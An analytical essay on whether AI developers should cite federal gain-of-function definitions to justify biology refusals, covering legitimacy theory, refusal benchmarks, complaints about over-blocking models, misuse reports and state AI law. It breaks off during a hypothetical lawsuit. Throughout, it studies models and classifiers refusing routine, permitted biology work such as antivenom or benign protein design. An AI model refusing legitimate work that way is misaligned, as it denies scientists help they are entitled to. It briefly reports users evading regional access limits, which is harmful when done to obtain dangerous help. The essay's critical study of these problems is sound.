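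Black's examples suggest that organizations have to make concessions to win support from others. The Financial Action Task Force wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce its standards against money laundering. They agreed to help, but the task force had to give up its blacklists of countries that didn't comply. ICANN, which manages internet domain names, kept changing its membership and procedures, partly to meet its critics' demands. According to one account Black cites, it ended up with little legitimacy from anyone.

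An AI developer that adopts the DGOF definition could end up in a similar position. American universities and federal officials may be pleased, but a biosecurity specialist may object that the definition leaves out almost all design work done on a computer. A scientist abroad may wonder why an American funding rule should limit her software, especially when the document it comes from also bars money for research in countries of concern. Social media companies that cite international human rights law have at least chosen a standard that isn't one country's. If the developer widens the rule to satisfy the specialist, it loses the match with federal policy that the universities liked.

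Black expects regulators to give way more readily to groups they depend on and that can pressure them. The federal government is one of those groups for an American developer whose models have been subject to export controls. Such a developer's citation of federal policy may therefore be better evidence of whom it needs to please than of which rule is best.

### Authority and expertise

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished practical from theoretical authority. A practical authority's instruction is itself a reason to act, and it replaces some of a person's own deliberation. A theoretical authority is an expert whose statements give people reason to believe something.

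Buchanan and Keohane use the related idea of a content-independent reason, which is a reason to follow a rule whatever one thinks of the rule itself. A club member has one once she has agreed to the club's rules. Similarly, a university that accepted funding on the condition that it report DGOF within 24 hours must do so even if it thinks 48 hours would do just as well. Expert advice doesn't give this kind of reason. If a virologist warns a colleague that an experiment is dangerous and then turns out to have confused two strains, the colleague no longer has that reason to stop.

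A federal research policy contains both kinds of reason. It gives instructions to people who accept federal money, and it also records a judgment about which experiments are dangerous. The argument about what a company can borrow goes as follows:

1. The government has authority over grant recipients because a funder may set terms for its money and the recipients accepted them.
2. A chatbot user, as a user, has accepted no such terms.
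3. A company that cites the policy therefore doesn't acquire the government's authority over that user.
4. The company can still use the policy as evidence of what experts judge dangerous, and as a shared reference for itself, its users and its critics.

The premise about funding is weaker than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane point out that consent normally has to be substantially voluntary to confer legitimacy, and that a small state's consent to join the WTO is hardly voluntary when staying out would be so costly. A research university that depends on federal grants is in much the same position, so the government's authority over it must rest partly on other grounds, such as elected officials' responsibility for spending public money. Those grounds don't cover people who receive none of that money.

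The premise about users has exceptions. A federally funded virologist has accepted the terms through her employer, so a chatbot that refuses to plan a DGOF experiment for her grant is refusing to help with something she isn't allowed to do anyway. But the terms don't govern her conversations with the chatbot. She might be asking about the seven outcomes because the policy requires her to work out whether her project counts, and a refusal would make it harder for her to comply.

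Raz's own theory offers a better objection. He didn't think authority needs consent. On his account, someone has authority over a person if following their instructions would help that person act on the reasons that already apply to her better than using her own judgment would. Users have good reason not to help cause an epidemic. If they would avoid it more reliably by deferring to the federal definition than by using their own judgment, the definition might have some authority over them after all, and the company could invoke it.

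Officials wrote a policy on which experiments the government should fund. This objection would be a serious problem for the argument if they had written one on what AI models should answer. A student who wants to know how influenza spreads can't use the policy's definition to decide whether her question is safe, so she would gain little by deferring to it. Still, the conclusion depends on current policies. A well-made federal standard for AI answers could give users a reason to defer that the research policy doesn't.

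Black's account of how regulators borrow legitimacy from the state supports the same conclusion. Private bodies can do it when state actors adopt their norms, as the European Union did with the standards of a private accounting board. But when a company quotes a federal definition on its own initiative, officials have done nothing to adopt the company's rules. ICANN's experience suggests that imitation isn't enough. According to a critic whom Black cites, ICANN modelled its procedures on those of a respected internet standards body and gained little from doing so.

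### How officials made the 2024 and 2026 policies

A policy's value as evidence depends on who deliberated and about what. In 2023 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of outside experts, recommended changes to the oversight system. The White House science office then asked the public for comments before it issued its policy in May 2024. Institutions had a year to prepare, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, they had drawn up plans to meet the requirements due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

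The 2026 policy gives less evidence of expert deliberation. It describes no public comment round, though there may have been one, and officials may well have consulted scientists privately. It also doesn't set out the evidence behind the seven outcomes. The policy does provide for some openness later. Agencies are to coordinate with "relevant stakeholders" on their guidance, the independent review body must report publicly each year, and the White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. This is awkward for a company that wants to cite expert deliberation, because the better-documented definitions are no longer in force.

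Neither version has the democratic backing of a statute passed by both houses of Congress. The 2026 policy does, however, carry out a president's executive order, and it cites a section of a 2023 appropriations act as a further basis for replacing the earlier policy. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presented the policy as a milestone in keeping the pledge of strong and transparent oversight he had made at his confirmation hearing. A long chain therefore connects voters to the definition, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that the public's influence can become merely nominal by the end of such a chain.

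Congress could give the policy a stronger democratic basis by passing a law on high-risk research. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills, including the Risky Research Review Act, which would create an executive-branch board to review federal funding for high-risk life-sciences research. But that law would cover funding, so it would not give anyone authority over chatbot users. A vote in Congress also would not make the scientific judgment more accurate. A company that cites the policy as evidence should care more about which experts took part than about which branch of government approved the result.

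It also matters what those experts were asked. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens, according to Nextgov, yet officials exempted almost all computational work from the 2026 policy. Their judgment that an experiment is too dangerous to fund is fair evidence that a model shouldn't help plan it. But they made no judgment that a company could cite on whether a model should help design a protein.

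### Whether a company needs to borrow at all

A company already has a source of authority over its users because they accept its terms of service when they sign up, much as members of a club accept its rules. If the terms forbid a kind of request, a user has some reason to comply even if she thinks the rule is silly, and no federal policy adds to that reason. So a company doesn't seem to need legitimacy from a public rule merely to refuse a request.

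But the terms of service do less to make a company's rules legitimate than they appear to. Black observes that legitimacy isn't necessarily a matter of legal validity, and few people read the terms before accepting them. Their consent counts for more if they can easily take a question elsewhere, as most people asking about a rash can, than if they are scientists whose work only one or two models can do.

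The terms also don't justify the rule to people who never agreed to them. Patients may wait longer for a vaccine because a classifier keeps interrupting the team developing it, and an epidemic would reach millions of people who have never used the product. The company has to defend the content of the rule to both groups, and the expert judgment in a public policy can help it do that.

### When borrowing adds legitimacy and when it only appears to

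A company's rule gains legitimacy from a government policy if the company names the text it relies on, if the people who wrote that text considered a question close to the company's own, and if the company's classifier follows the text in practice. The company also has to explain why a rule written for research should apply to conversations with an AI model. For example, its model might refuse to help plan laboratory work that would make a pathogen resist treatment. The company could cite the federal definition, explain that such an experiment is just as dangerous when a foundation funds it, and let users contest a refusal by showing that their project falls outside the definition. Users who reject the government's authority could still weigh that argument.

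If a company cites a public rule instead of arguing for its own, it gains only the appearance of legitimacy. It might refer to "federal guidelines" without naming any, or let users believe that the law requires a refusal when the policy is a funding condition. It might advertise a partnership with the government without disclosing what officials agreed to, or publish the DGOF definition while its classifier blocks most of toxicology. People who assume that the government has approved the rule could still accept it, perhaps for years. But a toxicologist who looks up the definition after a refusal will find that it doesn't cover her work, and she will have reason to doubt the company's next citation.

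## Does citing a federal category answer the charge that refusals are arbitrary?

Citing federal policy partly answers the charge, because it gives users a public text to compare with a refusal. But a citation can't make a classifier follow that text, and tests published in 2026 suggest that many biology refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its danger.

People often call a refusal arbitrary when it is merely strict. A refusal is arbitrary to the extent that the rule behind it is secret, unclear, changed too often for anyone to plan around, or not applied as announced. These are the four failures that fit a chatbot's content rules, out of eight in *The Morality of Law* (1964), where the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king who tries to make law and fails.

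It seems fair to hold an AI company to these tests, even though Fuller was writing about legal systems and accepted that a manager may depart from her own instructions to staff more freely than a court may depart from the law. The company could claim the manager's latitude because it is running a product, but a biologist who builds a month of analysis around a model needs to know in advance which steps it will refuse.

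The tests don't measure whether a rule is good. A company could announce that its model refuses every question containing the word "virus", apply the rule faithfully for years and pass all four. A critic who thinks a rule is too strict needs an argument other than arbitrariness.

### What a citation can satisfy

If a company announces that its model won't help with DGOF as the July 2026 policy defines it, the rule is immediately public because anyone can read the policy.

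The federal category is also clearer than a list of blocked fields such as virology. A scientist can read "making the agent resistant to useful drugs" and usually tell whether her project does that. The condition about serious consequences for society is harder to apply because it has no threshold, so two careful readers could disagree about whether a virus that causes mild disease in sheep meets it. The company could publish worked examples to settle such cases, but the clarity would then come from those examples rather than from the federal category.

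It is less clear whether citing a federal category makes refusals more stable. Federal definitions usually last for years, while a company can retrain a classifier in weeks. But a federal definition can also change completely, as happened in July 2026.

Citing a federal category does nothing by itself to meet the last test, because the company still has to build a classifier that follows the definition. But the citation makes failures easier to detect, because users can compare a refusal with the announced rule.

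### How consistently models refuse

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) is the most tightly controlled comparison. It uses 47 sets of three prompts that request the same protein-design task and differ only in the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a toxin from *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers labelled the three kinds of target benign, borderline and dual-use. A target counted as dual-use if its organism was on the select agent list or required the highest level of laboratory containment, or if a protein database labelled it a toxin. In May 2026 the researchers ran the 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models.

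Because the select agent list helps define the top tier, the results show roughly how closely refusals follow a federal list. A model that followed the list would answer the benign prompts and refuse the dual-use ones. The researchers measured this with Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. A score of 1 means the model refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 means it refuses both equally often.

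| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% for Llama to 94.6% for Kimi. Kimi refused nearly all the work on ordinary human proteins too, so its high rate doesn't show particular caution about dangerous work. GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts (51.9%) less often than benign ones, which is hard to reconcile with any rule based on danger. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused and 23 more, 21 of them about benign human proteins.

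A high score doesn't prove that a model has a good rule. A protein that binds a bacterial toxin might be the start of an antidote, and designing one doesn't make the toxin more dangerous, so a request to design one would not normally count as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. A company could justify refusing that request by citing the select agent list, but not by citing the DGOF definition.

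*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested longer jobs in which the model works as an agent that opens data files and runs software. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks. Of these, 61 are routine tasks taken from published research. One example is designing small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The other 46 are fictional jobs that look ordinary but conceal a hazard that the agent can find only by examining the attached data. In July 2026 the researchers reported results for 16 configurations, each a model paired with the software that operates it, and they ran every task three times on each configuration.

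Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the 61 routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the 46 hazardous ones. A biologist who brought all the routine tasks to the most permissive configuration would get about 4 refusals, compared with about 45 from the strictest. On the hazardous tasks, she would get between less than one refusal and about 29.

Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous tasks whose danger was concealed. The test's design partly explains this, because the routine tasks contained words such as "pathogen" and experts wrote the hazardous ones to avoid obvious warning signs. Still, a safeguard that tracked danger would have depended less on such wording. Configurations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), and Wintermute and colleagues concluded that surface wording probably triggered both kinds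 of refusal.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 prompts written by 15 specialists and sorted into three sets. The first set, of 249, covers the most dangerous knowledge, which the researchers think a model should withhold from almost everyone. Another 149, labelled "Biomedical DURC", are for verified scientists only. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary. The researchers put each prompt directly to 52 models ten times, without agents or data files.

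On the 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, the lowest share of any model, and its mistakes clustered near the boundary.

On 2 July the researchers repeated the test on four models they had first tested in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. The models' names were the same, so users had no obvious sign of the changes. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio's own summary of the work, takes the shifts as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards.

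Differences between companies are weak evidence that refusals are arbitrary, because one company may reasonably accept more risk than another. As Wintermute and colleagues point out, no single refusal profile is correct for every service. Changes within one service are harder to defend. GPT-5.5 might have refused a scientist's question in May and answered it in July, and citing an unchanged federal definition would not have explained why.

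### Whether shared words produced shared lines

If federal vocabulary were enough to settle which requests to refuse, people who use it should draw similar lines. Two of the benchmarks allow a rough check. BioTIER uses the DURC label and tags prompts about select agents. BioSecBench-Refusal sorts its tasks into categories adapted from the Fink Report, a 2004 study by the US National Research Council that identified seven kinds of experiment deserving extra review. Later federal categories drew heavily on that report, so the two benchmarks' vocabularies have a common source.

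A company that announced "we refuse DURC" could side with either Marshall and colleagues or Wintermute and colleagues, who draw the line in different places. BioTIER's DURC set includes detailed questions on how to measure the amount of a pathogen in a sample, and Marshall and colleagues would have a public model refuse them. Yet a vaccine laboratory can measure virus every day without meeting the three tests for federal DURC. Wintermute and colleagues regard refusing tasks drawn from published papers as stricter than the safeguards of scientific journals.

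Only 10 of BioTIER's 398 prompts drew refusals from every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Nine came from the most dangerous set, and the other was a DURC prompt about a select agent. That single DURC prompt is too little evidence that the federal list led the models to agree.

The three studies test borrowing only indirectly, because the researchers, not the developers, chose the vocabulary. A direct test would compare one company's refusals before and after it adopted a federal definition. The studies do show that a shared label still allows plenty of disagreement.

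Marshall and colleagues still want developers to converge on a shared operational definition of dangerous biology, so that a malicious user can't switch to a laxer model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 prompts, which limits how much safety one strict company can add. They also warn that uniform rules could create shared blind spots. Most of the 52 models already answered every question on one dangerous theme, and a common definition that omitted it would make that gap part of the standard.

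### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

The studies above mostly describe older models, but Fable 5 drew the same complaints. An anonymous biologist made them in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on the Cremieux blog. (The post's sponsor, Mechanize, builds training environments for AI coding agents.) The biologist wrote that safeguards like those Fable 5 launched with would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and might block everything for someone with a history of interest in biology.

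The biologist's stronger objection was that Anthropic justified strict safeguards partly by its own tests of what the model could do, and outsiders couldn't inspect the questions, settings or grading. The biologist instead examined one of the company's more accessible biology benchmarks and reported basic errors, including a question about a human organ whose data came from a mouse. This is indirect evidence about the private tests, and the biologist conceded that some of the criticisms might be mistaken and that the private tests could be "perfectly fine".

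The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes users whose sessions stopped midway through harmless tasks, and repeats one observer's joke that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. OpenAI has frustrated scientists too, and acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

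Anthropic replied in August that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic. The company said its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious user capabilities unavailable anywhere else. If that is right, it is a good reason to be strict, but it doesn't answer the biologist's objection, because outsiders can't check those assessments.

The launch block's one advantage over its replacement was predictability. A user who asked about biology could expect a less capable model to answer. The classifier that Anthropic rewrote in August lets far more questions through, which is better for nearly everyone, but a user whose question is near the boundary now has to guess whether it will get through.

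Anthropic also disclosed that the classifier has a "safety margin", a band of requests that are very likely benign but that it blocks out of caution. The company is therefore enforcing a wider rule than the one it thinks marks out dangerous content. If Anthropic adopted the DGOF definition, the classifier would still block requests in the margin, even though they fall outside the definition. Anthropic may have a sound reason to block them, such as the classifier's unreliability, but it couldn't justify those refusals by citing the definition. The company would do better to publish the margin as part of the rule, by naming the harmless kinds of work that it blocks because it can't yet separate them from dangerous ones.

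Customers' complaints seem to have had some effect. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it presented the model partly as a response to feedback about safeguards.

### Research whose purpose Anthropic could not determine

A harder case for any rule came in the same month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one case involved models other than Fable and Mythos. FOX Business reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that the document includes five cases of biological research. Anthropic banned the accounts. McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had got around regional restrictions and concealed the purpose of their work.

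Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes a case from May in which a scientist wanted Claude's help with a grant application for experiments to make chikungunya more harmful. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain. Anthropic called this gain-of-function research, according to WDBO. The company could not tell whether the scientist wanted a vaccine or a weapon, and it chose caution because missing a weapons programme could have severe consequences. It was worried partly because a military research institute was going to do the work. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that "a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning".

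The DGOF definition would have helped with the part of this decision that Anthropic found hardest. The definition depends on what an experiment is likely to produce, so the company wouldn't have needed to know what the scientist intended. An experiment designed to make a virus more harmful falls under the first of the seven outcomes. If it could also have serious consequences for society, as seems plausible for a virus that spreads through mosquitoes, it would count as DGOF whether the goal was a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic could have refused on that ground and said so.

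Citing the definition would also have required treating similar cases alike. It makes no exception for civilian laboratories, so a company that cited it would have to refuse the same application from an American medical school. If Anthropic would have helped the medical school, then its refusal was based on the institution rather than the biology. That can be a reasonable policy, since a weapons programme is more likely to be in a military institute than in a children's hospital, but DGOF doesn't describe that policy. The closest federal rule is a foreign policy measure, the ban on funding research in countries of concern.

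The company hardly needed a biological category to justify the bans, because users who evade regional restrictions break its terms whatever they are studying. A category matters more for deciding whether Claude should have helped a scientist who asked the same question openly and broke no access rule.

Citing the federal category might also have changed how people read the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers." Anthropic said it didn't know whether they were. Saying that the company blocks help with experiments that would make a virus more harmful, whatever their purpose, is less dramatic than saying it foiled a weapons plot, and easier to defend. The other biology cases might not have fitted the definition so well. A company that had committed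 itself to the definition would then have had to give another reason for blocking them or let them through. A rule does little to prevent arbitrary decisions if it never stops the company from refusing.

### The written rule and the classifier

Citing a federal category has some advantages. It tells users what the company refuses and gives outsiders a text that the company didn't write and can't quietly edit. It also gives people less reason to suspect self-interest. Anthropic judges how dangerous its own models are, decides which requests to block and offers vetted customers a version with fewer blocks, so a sceptic could suspect that commercial interests determine what it refuses. Nothing described above shows that they do, but a company that takes its rule from the government can more easily answer the suspicion, at least if it would keep the rule when it became inconvenient.

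All of these advantages belong to the written rule, but users encounter the classifier. In BioSecBench-Refusal, most refusals came from filters that the providers run before the model considers the task. OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. If such a filter blocks the antivenom researcher, whose work the federal definition doesn't cover, she learns from the definition only that the company isn't following it.

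Better classifiers would reduce the problem, but dangerous requests are rare, so even a good classifier would mostly block requests that the cited rule allows. In a hypothetical example, users send 100,000 biology requests, of which 100 ask for help with DGOF. A classifier that catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900 would block 2,093 requests, of which 1,998 fall outside the federal definition. If the company cited that definition in every refusal, it would give the wrong reason about 95% of the time.

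The company might still be right to run this classifier. It could be reasonable to interrupt two thousand conversations to stop 95 dangerous ones, particularly if the users get an answer from a less capable model. But to argue this, the company has to use its own figures to weigh the harm of interrupting harmless conversations against the harm of missing dangerous ones. Federal officials never considered that tradeoff, because a university committee reviews a few projects at length and doesn't have to judge thousands of messages in seconds.

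### What a company has to add

The company needs to publish the rule the classifier enforces, including any margin around it, but can keep its detection methods private. It should also date each version and announce changes, so that a laboratory halfway through a project knows why a request that worked in May is refused in July.

Refusals should come with reasons specific to the request. In RefusalBench, the judging models classified 2,218 of 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models as general appeals to safety policy. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects a few standard templates applied to very different requests. A scientist would learn much more from a message such as "blocked as possible work on drug resistance." A malicious user would also learn something from it, so the company might give the public only the broad category and give verified institutions more detail.

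Error rates would show whether the classifier follows the rule. A useful report would give the share of harmless requests it blocks and the share of dangerous ones it misses, broken down by field and by the outcome the company is trying to prevent. The 85% cut in fallbacks that Anthropic announced in August doesn't measure either rate. Outside tests can provide some of this information. SecureBio keeps a public tracker of refusals on harmful and harmless prompts. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, but Marshall and colleagues state that the funders had no say in the prompts or the analysis.

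An appeal lets the user provide information that the classifier didn't have. The antivenom team could send its protocol to a reviewer trained in biology, who would compare the project with the published rule and either restore access or name the part of the rule that applies. This would be slow and expensive, and reviewers would face the difficulties that Marshall and colleagues list for any system of verified access: people share credentials, and checking who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend. A company could start with institutions that already have a review committee, and train the classifier on each successful appeal as an example of work it should allow.

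## Does borrowing federal definitions help a company with regulators and courts?

Borrowing a federal definition gives a company little legal protection and can create new obligations. The main AI statutes have their own definitions of biological risk, and developers get no benefit under them from following a research-funding policy. In a negligence suit, following the policy would be one piece of evidence that the company took care. The most certain legal consequence is that once a company announces that it follows a definition, regulators can hold it to that announcement.

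Much of the rest is conjecture. The general doctrines are long settled, but no court appears to have applied them to a case in which a chatbot helped someone cause an outbreak.

### How AI laws define biological risk

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, set the pattern for other states. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the statute, shows that its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes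 more than $1 billion in property damage. Qualifying incidents include those in which a model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon.

The terms DURC, PEPP and DGOF don't appear in SB 53, or in the matching definitions in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

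The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks". Under the code of practice that independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025, these include the risk that a model enables biological attacks or accidents, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build. The code doesn't use the American research categories.

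The state definitions and the federal one cover different things. If a model coaches someone through growing a dangerous natural bacterium for an attack, this could be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it probably isn't DGOF because nobody has enhanced the bacterium. If a model summarises a published paper on making a virus more transmissible, the experiment may be DGOF, but SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company that used only the DGOF definition as its biology rule would leave out the first case and might refuse the second, though SB 53 doesn't require that refusal.

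| Law | Biological risk covered | Outside documents that earn legal credit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | Federal rules on incident reporting, if the state designates them |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Federal rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation and independent audits, if the state designates them |
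| EU AI Act and code of practice | Enabling attacks or accidents | The code itself and, later, European harmonised standards |

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois clause as a way for compliance with federal AI safety requirements to satisfy the corresponding state ones. The July 2026 policy is a poor candidate because it covers grants for virology. It has a 24-hour reporting rule, risk mitigation plans and audits, but those duties concern laboratory projects.

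California does plan to follow federal definitions for the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Each year, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, and it must align them with federal law where that suits the statute's purposes. These terms determine which companies the law covers and have nothing to do with biology.

California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. CBS News, in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, describes it as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law. An auditor checking a biology safeguard under SB 53 would therefore start from SB 53's definition of the risk, so SB 813 doesn't fill the gap.

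### Whether a research policy counts as a national standard

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The New York and Illinois laws contain almost the same words. A company might say that it meets this duty partly by adopting the DGOF definition.

SB 53 doesn't define "national standards", so a company has some basis for arguing that the federal policy counts as one. The White House issued the policy, it applies across federal agencies, and it sets out criteria that a company could build into a framework. The opposing argument seems stronger, because "standards" in technology regulation usually means documents from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has published guidance on managing AI risk. California's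 companion law on auditors, AB 1405, also supports this reading. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors must include an operating procedure when they register, and it must refer to standards from NIST, the International Organization for Standardization and national auditing bodies.

Whether the policy counts as a "standard" matters less than it seems to, because the statute requires only a description. A company gets no presumption of safety for citing ten standards, and it could presumably explain why it doesn't use a particular one. A company that finds the policy useful can cite it whether or not it counts as a standard.

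A federal definition could be useful elsewhere in the framework. SB 53 does not define "biological weapon" and requires developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A company could turn the seven outcomes in the federal definition of dangerous gain-of-function research into tests, much as Pannu and colleagues adapted the 2024 categories, and add tests for help with natural pathogens. SB 53 also requires the company to publish a report with each new model that lists any generally applicable restrictions on use, and the company could word one of those restrictions using a federal definition.

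A company that puts the definition in its framework can be fined for not following it. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut them from $10 million and $30 million, and that enforcement starts in January 2027. These sums are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a public finding that it broke its own biosafety rules could do much more harm by damaging trust in it.

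The wording of a company's promise determines whether a missed request would violate its framework. "Our models will not assist DGOF research" becomes false the first time a classifier fails. The company could instead write, "We operate a classifier designed to detect requests for help with DGOF, and we publish its error rate," which can remain true after a failure. SB 53 doesn't specify whether each missed request would be a separate violation.

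From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law firm Akerman loosely compares the law to securities regulation, because on its face it doesn't empower the state to decide which models or outputs are good or bad. The state requires disclosure, and the auditor checks whether the company does what it disclosed. An auditor can test a precise definition more easily than a vague promise to block "high-risk biology". This gives a company a reason to borrow the federal definitions if its classifier works well, and to stay vague if it doesn't.

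### Rules that may come later

A company might borrow federal definitions now, hoping to be ready when federal law reaches private research. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gives some reason to expect such a law. It gave officials 180 days, until 1 November 2025, to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" DGOF research that has no federal funding. Where the government lacked the necessary powers, they were to send the president a legislative proposal by the same date.

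The July 2026 policy came more than eight months after that deadline, and the US government still described regulation of private research as something an interagency group would explore. The policy encourages an end to DGOF worldwide, regardless of who funds it, but this encouragement is not binding. Officials may have made more progress than the text shows.

Bills in Congress don't yet fill the gap. The Risky Research Review Act concerns federal funding. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a 2026 proposal from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, concerns the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such a law would bind private companies, but it would naturally cover which genetic sequences a supplier may sell and to whom, so adopting the DGOF definition would not help an AI developer comply with it.

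Adopting the federal definition early helps a company only if Congress passes a law on private research, the law keeps today's definition, and it covers AI model outputs as well as laboratory work. If the chances of these are, for illustration, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the previous step, the combined chance is 4%. Doubling all three figures raises it to 32%. Even if all three happened, the benefit would be small, since a developer can usually rewrite a content rule and retrain a classifier during the notice period before a law takes effect.

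The condition about definitions is especially doubtful. In 2025, the Congressional Research Service warned that it was unclear whether the old distinction between DURC and gain-of-function research would survive the new policy, and it did not. The definition of DGOF also widened between the executive order and the policy. The order covered research that would "seek or achieve" one of the outcomes, and the policy adds research with a substantial risk of achieving one. The policy also adds animals and plants to the outcome on susceptibility, which mentioned only human populations in the order.

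Federal AI law may also take another form. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that AI executives met President Trump in late September 2026 to endorse a federal approach that favours industry self-regulation over government oversight. California's governor wants national regulation instead, and has ordered officials to speed up the state's audit system. Neither side is proposing to make the DGOF definition a rule for chatbots, so a developer preparing for future law would probably do better to get its safeguards ready for an outside auditor.

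### What negligence law does with an outside standard

To win a negligence suit against a company, a person must show that it owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that the failure harmed them. American courts have three settled ways of using an outside standard to judge whether a defendant took enough care.

Following industry custom, meaning what others in the same business normally do, helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if the boats had carried working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company would struggle even to show that the DGOF definition is customary, since OpenAI's footnote is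 the only clear example of a developer adopting it. The company would have a much stronger case that classifiers and identity checks are customary.

In many states, a company that breaks a safety statute without an excuse is negligent as a matter of law if legislators meant the statute to prevent the kind of accident that occurred and to protect the kind of victim who was harmed. Breaking the DGOF policy can't have this effect, because the policy isn't a statute and doesn't bind the developer.

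Complying with a statute is evidence of due care, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more, because legislators often set only a minimum. A car maker can meet every federal safety standard and still lose a lawsuit over a badly placed fuel tank, unless federal law preempts the claim.

A company that voluntarily follows the DGOF definition has an even weaker argument than the car maker, because it is using a rule from a neighbouring field as a guide rather than complying with a law that applied to it. Courts often let juries hear about non-binding safety codes, so a judge would probably admit the definition if an expert explained why it was relevant. The jury could then give it as much or as little weight as it liked.

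Legislators can offer more protection than this. BillTrack50 summarises what appears to be an early version of SB 813, which would have given a developer a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, leaving the plaintiff to prove otherwise. According to Mondaq, one of the two laws that California finally passed says, more vaguely, that an audit can help mitigate liability. Both measures tie the protection to a check of the actual system, and a company that merely copied a federal definition would have no comparable evidence.

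### A hypothetical suit

Suppose a company announces that its model refuses to help with DGOF research but answers other biology questions freely. A man asks it how to obtain and grow a natural pathogen. He doesn't plan to enhance the pathogen, so the company's classifier doesn't block the conversation, and the model corrects several of his mistakes. He infects 60 people, and their families sue the company.

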